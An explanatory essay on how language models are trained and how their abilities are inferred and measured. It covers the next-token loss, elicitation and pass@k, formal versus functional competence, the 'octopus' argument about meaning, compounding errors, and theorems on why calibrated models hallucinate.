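# Inferring what a language model can do from how it was trained, and the risk of mistaking fluency for competence

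## What language models are trained to do, and what counts as an ability

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models. Developers train the network on a very large body of text rather than programming its abilities by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do.

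People usually infer what a language model can do from its training or its writing. They may learn that it was trained to predict words, or that its data covered most of the public web, and draw conclusions about its abilities from that. Or they may read its clear, confident prose about tax law and assume that it knows tax law. Either inference can lead to an overclaim, which credits a model with more ability than the evidence supports, or an underclaim, which credits it with less, a usage that follows the title of *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). "Its data included the medical textbooks, so it can diagnose" is an overclaim from training. "It only predicts the next word, so it cannot reason" is an underclaim if nothing else supports it. Fluent prose makes readers more likely to overclaim, an effect that researchers have measured in experiments with human judges, while a clumsy or oddly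 formatted answer can lead readers to dismiss a model even when the substance is right.

### Next-token prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the source text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the loss is

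L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the average of −log p(next token given the preceding text). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.8, that token costs 0.22 nats; if it gave 0.1, the cost is 2.30. Certainty about the right token costs nothing. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the average falls, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

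The loss formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so a false sentence in the corpus is as good a target as a true one. It also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a single number decides whether a 200-token worked solution is right. If the probability of the correct number drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the average loss over the passage rises by only about 0.01 nats, but the model goes from usually getting the answer right to usually getting it wrong. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in what a user would call ability. The loss also depends only on the probability the network gives the number, not on whether the network computed the number, recalled it or guessed it from the surrounding words.

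### From base model to deployed system

This first phase, pretraining, yields a base model, which continues text. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since documents of both kinds exist. Developers then put the model through post-training, which has other objectives. Supervised instruction tuning applies the same kind of loss as pretraining to curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the scores it gives the language model's answers. Direct preference optimisation fits the language model to such comparisons without a separate scoring model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a reward when an automatic check succeeds, for instance when a mathematical answer matches the known one or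 a program passes its tests. Many reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are trained with this last method.

Training recipes vary considerably between models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that the instruction-following Llama 3 models were trained with supervised tuning and preference optimisation, K2-V2 with supervised tuning alone, and OLMo 2 and 3 with supervised tuning, preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The phrase "trained to predict the next token" fully describes only the training of a base model.

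Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, builds his account on the difference between the pretraining objective and the deployed system that people use. The deployed system combines the model with standing instructions, document retrieval, tools, stored memory, filters and a decoding policy, which is the rule that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, while temperature sampling draws at random from a sharpened or flattened version of the distribution. The model's weights no longer change at this stage, but designers adjust the other components to suit the product's purpose.

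Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism, but he disputes that the training objective sets the limits of what the system can do. He cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, though some of that gap could come from differences between the models. His second example avoids this problem by comparing the same model with and without retrieved documents, which raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of factual questions by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent. Results also depend on the people using the model. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than that second group.

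A claim about ability has to specify whether it is about the base model or the whole system. A hospital choosing software needs to know what the whole system can do. A researcher studying what a model can learn from text prediction alone needs to test the base model, because database lookups would confound the results.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

Linguists have long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence while still knowing the grammar. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, applied this distinction to language models. They define a model as competent at a task to the extent that its predictions depend only on the properties that determine the right answer. For example, a model choosing between "cross" and "crosses" should use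 the number of the subject and ignore any phrase inserted after it. They test this by altering the model's internal representation of a property and observing whether the prediction changes. Most assessments rely on behaviour instead because this method requires access to the network's internals and a task whose causes the experimenter already knows.

In behavioural terms, performance is what a model did on a particular test and set-up. A capability is what it can do reliably under stated conditions when suitably prompted and equipped. Elicitation is how an evaluator brings out a capability, by choosing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and thinking time.

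*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts the idea of capability into a formula. Take a distribution of questions Q, a distribution of prompts P and a score m. The capability is present in model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, with q drawn from Q and p from P,

where the average has to stay significantly above the baseline τ and to survive small changes in the wording of questions and prompts. For a multiple-choice test with four options, a natural baseline is 0.25. Single items carry little weight under this definition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the same point about failures: one wrong answer may come from an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a script that misread the output. A single impressive success deserves as much caution.

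The false-belief test shows why the definition of an ability should include the wording of the task. In the test, a character puts an object somewhere, someone moves it, and the reader has to say where the character believes it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 192 versions to 17 models. Wording the question as "X thinks the book is in the …" helped the models when the character had missed the move and hurt them when the character had watched it. Wording it as "X goes to get the book from the …" had the opposite effects. An evaluator who used only the first wording and only false beliefs would have overestimated how consistently these models track what a character knows.

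*The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by directly intervening on the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which need further training. The two look alike until someone has tried hard to elicit the capability. If a model succeeds at a task, and not through luck or memorization, it has the capability under that set-up. A failure shows only that that attempt at elicitation did not work, so claiming that a model cannot do something requires a wider search than claiming that it can.

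The number of attempts shows how much elicitation can move a result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.01) has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (k = 100). A user who asks only once has a 99 per cent chance of getting a failed answer. Evaluators average results over all the problems in a benchmark, so very different models can get the same score. A model with a 1 per cent chance on every problem and a model that always solves the same 1 per cent of problems and no others both average 1 per cent on a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model's average rises to about 63 per cent, while the second's stays at 1 per cent.

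Whether the 63 per cent counts as ability depends on whether the user can tell which attempts failed. When a program can check each answer, as with code that has to pass tests, the user can discard the failures and keep the success. Without such a check, the user can't pick out the correct answer from the 99 or so wrong ones. Guessing also inflates the measure, since choosing at random among four options gives at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the size of p so that "lucky guesses" are not mistaken for stable capability. Below a lower threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a higher one, the model solves the problem reliably. The formula also assumes that attempts vary. Under strict greedy decoding, every attempt produces the same text, so further attempts don't raise the chance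 of success.

Memorization can mislead in a similar way. A model's training data may contain test questions or answers, a problem called contamination, which can raise the model's score even if it lacks the corresponding ability. Researchers have tried to measure this effect.

### Formal and functional competence

Inferring a model's abilities from its fluent text conflates two kinds of competence that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", even though the singular "bedroom" is next to the verb, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English while "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge,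 keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A model can show formal but not functional competence with the same sentence. For example, models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" well, but when told that the syntax has improved, they can fail to infer that the semantics has too.

We can usually infer thought from fluency in human speakers, because the people who talk to us also know things and have reasons for what they say. Mahowald and colleagues call the same inference about machines the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They also identify its contrapositive, the belief that a system that reasons badly must be a bad model of language.

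They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Imaging studies find a network of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Imaging shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. Aphasia, the loss of language that typically follows a stroke, gives a more direct test. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, the form that affects both speech and comprehension. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and one named only 2 out of 60 in writing. The paper concludes that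 people can understand events without an intact language network, even though the network is normally active when they do so.

Not all the patient evidence agrees. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, a review, describes work by Baldo and coworkers in which stroke patients with worse language also did worse on card-sorting and visual puzzles. Aphasic patients had more trouble with puzzles that required reasoning about relations than with simple pattern matching. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* attributes the disagreement to which patients were studied. Many of the well-known patients had lost grammar but could still match words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech; patients who had lost that as well reasoned poorly. This objection applies to the two people just described,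 who scored well on word–picture matching. But a stroke that destroys core language may also damage neighbouring tissue, and a correlation across patients cannot show which loss caused the poor reasoning. There is good evidence that a lot of reasoning survives the loss of grammar and speech, but whether reasoning is entirely independent of language is still disputed.

This supplies a distinction to test on artificial networks, though it proves nothing about them. One small piece of evidence comes from the order of learning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model through pretraining and found that it began to produce well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Tests of school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching transition in that range.

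### Do models keep the two apart?

In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their judgment about functional competence is now dated. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, credited intensive post-training with marked gains in reasoning, though they still saw a gap between the two kinds of competence. They investigated whether the two rely on separate mechanisms inside a model.

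The researchers looked for circuits, small sets of connections that suffice for a task. To test a candidate circuit for verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" while replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity recorded on "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit contained what the task needs. For each task, in each of five base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the full model's performance. Five tasks were formal, such as agreement and the plurals of invented nouns, and five were functional, such as remembering which object is in which box or recalling a capital city.

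The answer depended on the measure. The first measure was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the total number in either. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, a small difference. Nothing in these models resembled the brain's single language network. The second measure was how much of one task's performance another task's circuit can recover. The medians were 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between formal and functional tasks, depending on which type the circuit came from. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by this measure, the formal ones clustered together. They regard the measure as informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most to a task, but the absolute numbers are low.

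Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, narrowed the question to arithmetic and controlled for wording. Models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit to spell out the same expression. The circuit therefore depended more on the task than on the notation. Across five models, arithmetic and linguistic circuits were largely separate, even when the linguistic task was parsing short sentences structured much like the arithmetic expressions.

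Both studies used small models and scored very short answers, often a single token, whereas a reasoning model writes pages before it replies. Separate circuits make it easier to see how a network could write a grammatical sentence about a sum using components that contribute little to calculating it, but they wouldn't show how well either circuit works.

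## The argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning

A model can write grammatical sentences without attaching any meaning to them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no model trained only on text can learn meaning, regardless of its size or how much text it is trained on. At the time, papers and news reports were crediting models such as BERT and GPT-2 with "understanding" language.

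### Form, meaning and the octopus

The argument depends on how its terms are defined. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting the salt. Meaning is a relation that pairs expressions with intents:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent behind it. Between the two lies conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. "Can you pass the salt?" conventionally asks about an ability, though people normally say it to get the salt.

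The argument then runs as follows.

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on predicting text, so its data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not tell a learner who lacks the language what speakers use them for.
4. Such a model therefore has no way to learn meaning.

To illustrate the argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and communicating through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs two sticks and asks for advice.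 Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no experience of coconuts, catapults or bears.

Bender and Koller make the same point with code and photographs. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, but is never shown one running, and then has to execute a program. Or suppose it is trained on English text and a set of unrelated photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, and say that the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

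They also cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings count against the claim that children learn a language just by hearing it. They are weaker evidence about machines, which learn by a different procedure and from far more text than any child hears.

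### The bear and the sum

In two appendices, Bender and Koller put GPT-2 in the octopus's place. They used a version with 774 million parameters and printed the first five completions of each prompt without picking the best or worst.

In the first prompt, a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist begins to advise him. One GPT-2 completion told him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another told him to hold the sticks over his head, saying this would stop his heart, and a third told him to strap them to his chest. Changing the characters made a big difference to the advice, and when Crocodile Dundee gave it, it was "Just hug it and die." GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but its advice was useless. Bender and Koller thought this was because the model did not know what the prompt meant.

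The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story instead of giving a number. The paper concludes that such a sum lies "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. If "current" applies to the whole sentence, the claim covers only the models of the time, but it could also cover every model that anyone could train this way. The second reading fits the paper better, since its argument is about what such training can achieve in principle. Five completions from one model could not establish so broad a claim, though the paper does qualify it with "we would argue".

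OpenAI released GPT-3, a larger model also trained only on text, the same year. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a guide to teaching the debate, counts the prediction about integer addition as failed and cites work on teaching arithmetic to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

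These successes do not show much understanding. People often write that three plus five is eight, so a model could complete the sentence from memory. Completing it is enough to refute the prediction, but doesn't show that the model can add. Michael similarly points out that the bear example was about coping with something new, whereas GPT-3 may have been recalling official advice to hikers. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis also recorded that GPT-3 failed at a good deal of everyday reasoning.

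GPT-2's failures are no easier to interpret. GPT-2 was a base model, and "Three plus five equals" could be a line of dialogue in a story. Several of the completions read like fiction. Michael calls this an out-of-task test because it scores the model on truth, although training rewarded likelihood. Writers seldom state the obvious and often report the unusual, so the most likely next word may make the sentence false. A wrong answer may then reflect how the evaluator asked the question, which is a problem of elicitation.

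### Does the failed prediction damage the thesis?

Samuel Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the thesis under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. If meaning links language to a reality outside it, a system that deals only with language has no access to meaning. But he points out that this implies nothing about how well the system can do tasks that involve only text. A translation system could build a rich model of the world from text, use it to interpret each sentence, and translate accurately, yet still have no access to meaning under this definition.

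Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, in which translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

The thesis can be reconciled with the arithmetic result in the same way. But if it is compatible with any performance in text, it can't be used to predict performance in text without a further premise about behaviour. Bender and Koller offer one. They argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner could instead infer a general rule from the pairs, as one can for addition.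 Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who recorded how the stars moved before they understood why. Many theories may fit such data, and a preference for simpler ones helps to choose among them. He notes that the octopus, unlike the astronomers, cannot influence what it observes, which may affect how fast it learns. Still, he sees no clear reason why it could not work out a theory of the world above the sea.

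The result also weakens the explanation of GPT-2's errors. If GPT-2 failed at the sum because it lacked meaning, GPT-3 should have failed too, since both trained on text alone. A defender could reply that arithmetic was a poor example, because text records sums far more completely than what it is like to handle a coconut. That reply would preserve the thesis, but it would require dropping the claim in the appendix.

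Bender and Koller's weaker prediction, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", has not been refuted. Koller said in the conference discussion that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a system. Michael observes that passing any number of tests cannot refute the claim that there is some other test the system would fail. He reads the octopus as an illustration of what the training data lack, as Bender did in the same discussion. The thought experiment would make a poor test in any case. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that it sets no specific conditions on the two speakers. If B had never heard of bears, a vague answer from B would be natural.

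### Underclaims and "stochastic parrots"

Bowman worried mainly about how other researchers used the argument. One paper cited it for the claim that particular models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in test data, which the octopus thought experiment cannot show. Another cited the impossibility of learning meaning from form as a reason to adopt a new training technique, even though the technique still trained the model on form alone.

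The phrase "stochastic parrot" can lead to the same mistake. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender and several colleagues, introduced it to describe a model that strings linguistic forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. As a description of the training data, the phrase restates the thesis. But many people take it to mean that a model can only repeat or recombine what it has read, which is a claim about ability and needs evidence from tests.

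The 2021 paper cited test results to support its claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place in LM-driven approaches". Bowman objects to how the test creators chose their questions. If they keep only the questions that a given system gets wrong, that system scores zero however able it is, and similar systems also score badly. The creators of these tests used weak models to filter the questions, which avoids the extreme case but can still distort scores by an unknown amount.

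Researchers have also understated what models can do by relying on old results. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered reading passages in ways that fooled question-answering systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019 another model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. On a small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 per cent.

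He thought underclaiming could backfire on the people who do it. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system cannot understand language. It may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

### How much is missing from text?

Several replies attack the third premise, that expressions alone do not tell a learner what speakers use them for. The Java example shows a weakness in this premise. Programmers often publish code with unit tests, which state that a function should return a certain output for a certain input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn something about running programs from these tests, but they say that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. That would be partial grounding, a link between form and something beyond it. Michael doubts that the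 model needs such help, because to predict what follows "assertEquals(f(x)," it already has to work out what the function f returns for x.

Michael also imagines an octopus that has learned from conversation where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but has no idea what any of these look like. Then it comes ashore, and A shows it what the ends of each scale mean. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that text supplied most of the structure it needed to learn the word, and a small "toehold" in the world supplied the rest. Bender agreed in the conference discussion that a learner with a toehold could in principle get "a long ways", though she may not have meant that it could reach understanding.

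Some evidence for this shared structure comes from comparing networks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word representations from language models onto representations from vision models closely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. If they fit the map using matched words and images, those pairs already provide some link between words and the world.

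Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence: relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains its appeal as an answer to the octopus argument. A text-only model has no direct causal contact with bears, so if representing bears requires such contact, the model cannot do it. A matching structure might let the model represent bears without that contact. But one structure can fit several things. An octopus that had light and dark reversed could place its colour words at the same distances from one another as an octopus that had them right, so the distances would not reveal the mistake.

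Another reply distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege separated a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so a person can understand both without knowing that they name the same planet. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), whether models understand depends on which kind of meaning is at issue, and their representations can arguably carry sense. Bender and Koller had granted that networks capture similarities between words, but regarded this as only a weak reflection of meaning.

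*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) goes further and holds that a language model can in principle acquire an understanding similar to a human's. It claims that arguments to the contrary amount to dualism, the view that mind is separate from the physical world. But Bender and Koller's argument is not dualist, because it allows that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with pictures or interaction.

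Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure what is missing. Let U be an utterance, M the meaning that the speaker intends and C the context, which covers both the situation and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about meaning that remains after someone reads the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

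The first is ambiguity that remains even when the reader knows the context. The second is what the context would resolve. If there are n possible meanings, with n greater than 2, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(n − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose there are three possible meanings and the utterance leaves them equally likely. Then H(M | U) is about 1.58 bits and p is one third, the same as guessing. A larger model or corpus would not help. One of the paper's test cases is Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun and rely on the listener to work out whom they mean.

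This bound is narrower than the octopus thesis. It applies equally to a person who sees the utterance without its context, and it is severe only where context matters a lot. A chatbot also reads the earlier messages in a conversation, so it has part of the context in the formula. Cheng and Cotterell note that the most capable models no longer train on text alone, because human feedback adds information about whether an answer communicated successfully. They take this as partial support for the sceptics. Read strictly, then, the thesis is about base models, which most people never use.

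### Keeping the training objective in view

Some researchers recommend describing models in terms of their training objective, so that familiar words do not imply more than the evidence supports. When a user asks a base model for the capital of Peru, the network computes which words are likely to come next, given the text it learned from. "Lima" is both a good answer and a likely continuation. But a likely continuation isn't always a good answer, because the model learns to predict lines from novels and song lyrics in the same way as facts. After training on human feedback, the model computes which likely words people would approve of.

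On this view, one can say that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does. "Believes" suggests more, since a believer can check a claim against the world and change its mind. The word is less misleading for a system that looks things up and corrects its statements, although the network inside is still a predictor. Adding images helps less than one might expect, since a model may report a dog only because the picture shows a kennel. A robot acts in the physical world, but if its language component learned from text alone, it did not learn language by interacting with other speakers, so "believes" can mislead there too.

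A model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons, because the validity of a logical argument does not depend on what its words refer to. An objection to the claim that a model reasons has to be based on how the model reaches its conclusions.

This advice protects against overclaims, but the objective specifies only what training rewards, not what a network has to compute to earn the reward.

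### What it takes to predict text well

Predicting text well can require modeling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. A model that has followed the clues will give the right name a higher probability than one that has not. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas similarly argues that because people write with beliefs and goals, a model can better predict what they will write next if it infers those beliefs and goals from what they have already written.

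A learner can infer some hidden causes from their effects alone. Michael gives the example of hidden Markov models, in which unseen states generate a sequence of observations. A learner that assumes the right kind of model can sometimes recover those states from the observations. Researchers have also found internal representations of the board in a network trained only on lists of Othello moves.

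The detective-novel argument rebuts the claim that a text predictor's objective prevents it from having a model of the world, but it doesn't show that a particular predictor has one. The culprit's name may be only one of the novel's 100,000 tokens, and the loss gives it no extra weight. If there are five suspects, solving the case instead of guessing reduces the loss on that token by log 5, or 1.61 nats, but reduces the average loss by only 0.000016 nats, so training rewards the detective work very slightly. A model could also get the name right because it had read a review that gave away the ending, or because it had learned that novelists favour the least likely suspect.

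A low average loss therefore does not guarantee any particular skill. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* describes enthusiasts' argument that more computing power and data will keep lowering the loss and so lead to human-level AI, and rejects that conclusion. It predicted that larger models would more readily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that this would achieve little. Later systems have reasoned far better than the essay predicted. But developers trained many of them by reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so their success does not show that a lower loss would have been enough.

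## What can be proved from the training objective and the architecture

Mathematical arguments can show more about what a model can do than its average loss can, because they prove limits or guarantees from how a model learns, generates text or processes its input. These proofs apply only to models that meet their assumptions, and deployed systems often don't.

### Do small errors ruin long texts?

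Language models generate text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms them on long outputs. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that a text of n tokens contains no error is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent of the time.

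The algebra is right, so any objection has to concern the assumptions. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumptions that errors are independent and that every token carries the same risk. The argument also depends on errors being permanent. If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of tokens but later repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of an unrepaired error is 0.0001 per token, and a 1,000-token text ends up correct about 90 per cent of the time.

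Newer versions of the argument still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that adding tokens never brings the two closer. That is reasonable if every token counts towards the result, but it doesn't fit a reasoning model, which can write a wrong line in its chain of thought, spot the mistake and still give the right answer.

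Tokens also differ in difficulty. After "the United States of", almost any model will continue correctly. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context. They propose separate error rates for k "key" tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, the error rate on each (e_key) is 0.01 and the other tokens are never wrong, the text is correct about 40 per cent of the time. But if the key share stays at 9 per cent as the text gets longer, the chance that it is correct still decays exponentially, to about 0.01 per cent at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n, or stops growing. They have not fitted the model to data, so this remains a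 hypothesis.

They also argue that independent errors could not explain why taking a majority vote over several answers improves accuracy, which it did by 17.9 points on one set of school mathematics problems. This argument is less convincing, because voting could help even if errors were independent. Correct answers would agree, while wrong answers would tend to differ from one another.

Dependence between errors can lower accuracy as well as raise it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a case in which earlier mistakes stay in the context and raise the error rate at each later step. If the rate starts at q and the effect has strength c, the rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate is about 0.0027 at step 100 and 0.0072 at step 200. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper does not estimate q or c from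 real models.

Long outputs from current models can be used to test LeCun's formula. Under the formula, a model that writes a correct 1,000-token program half the time must have an e of about 0.07 per cent. For a 10,000-token solution, e must be about 0.007 per cent. Reasoning models regularly write thousands of tokens before reaching a correct answer, so an effective error rate of 1 per cent is far too high for them. A defender can choose a smaller e, but then the formula can't predict failure at any particular length until someone measures e. Accuracy may well fall as outputs get longer, but experiments would have to measure how fast.

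### Why a calibrated base model makes up facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models must hallucinate at a certain rate even if their training data contain no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a general rule. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model gives pieces of information probabilities that match how often they occur in real text.

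*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

Suppose the corpus contains 100 million true statements, each giving one person's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of statements about such people, here 0.2.

This rate estimates how often a new statement from the same source will be about someone who is not in the corpus. If we remove a random statement and look for the same person in the rest of the corpus, we fail 20 per cent of the time, so a new statement will be about an unfamiliar person about as often. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The model's errors are about people who do not appear in the corpus at all, since it may have memorised the 20 million birthdays that appear once.

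Now suppose users ask the base model for birthdays, and ask about each person as often as the source mentions them. The model has no relevant information for about 20 per cent of questions. Since the corpus always gives a date, a calibrated model gives one too, and it can do no better than guess among 365 dates. It gets 364 out of 365 of these guesses wrong, so its overall error rate is about 19.9 per cent.

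The theorem also allows for chance in the sample and for imperfect calibration:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In the example, with δ = 0, it gives a minimum error rate of 18.0 per cent. If the corpus had only 1 million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum would be 7.7 per cent, because the allowance for chance is larger.

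Abstaining removes the minimum error rate by raising δ. This quantity depends on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, or 1/364. δ is the difference between the share of the model's answers that pass this threshold and the share of the source's answers that do. A model that guesses evenly gives each unknown date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. Only its answers about familiar people pass, so both shares are 0.8 and δ is zero. A model that always replies "I don't know" about unfamiliar people gives that reply a probability of 1. Its share rises to 1, while the source's stays at 0.8. δ is then 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. This model makes no errors, but it predicts the corpus less well because the corpus always gives a date.

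Pretraining favours models that guess. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a small δ. Post-training has other objectives and can move a model away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This measure of calibration differs from the one in the theorem, but the change is in the expected direction.

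The theorem therefore does not show that deployed systems must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Search tools help by supplying facts missing from the training data, but a model may still guess when the search finds nothing.

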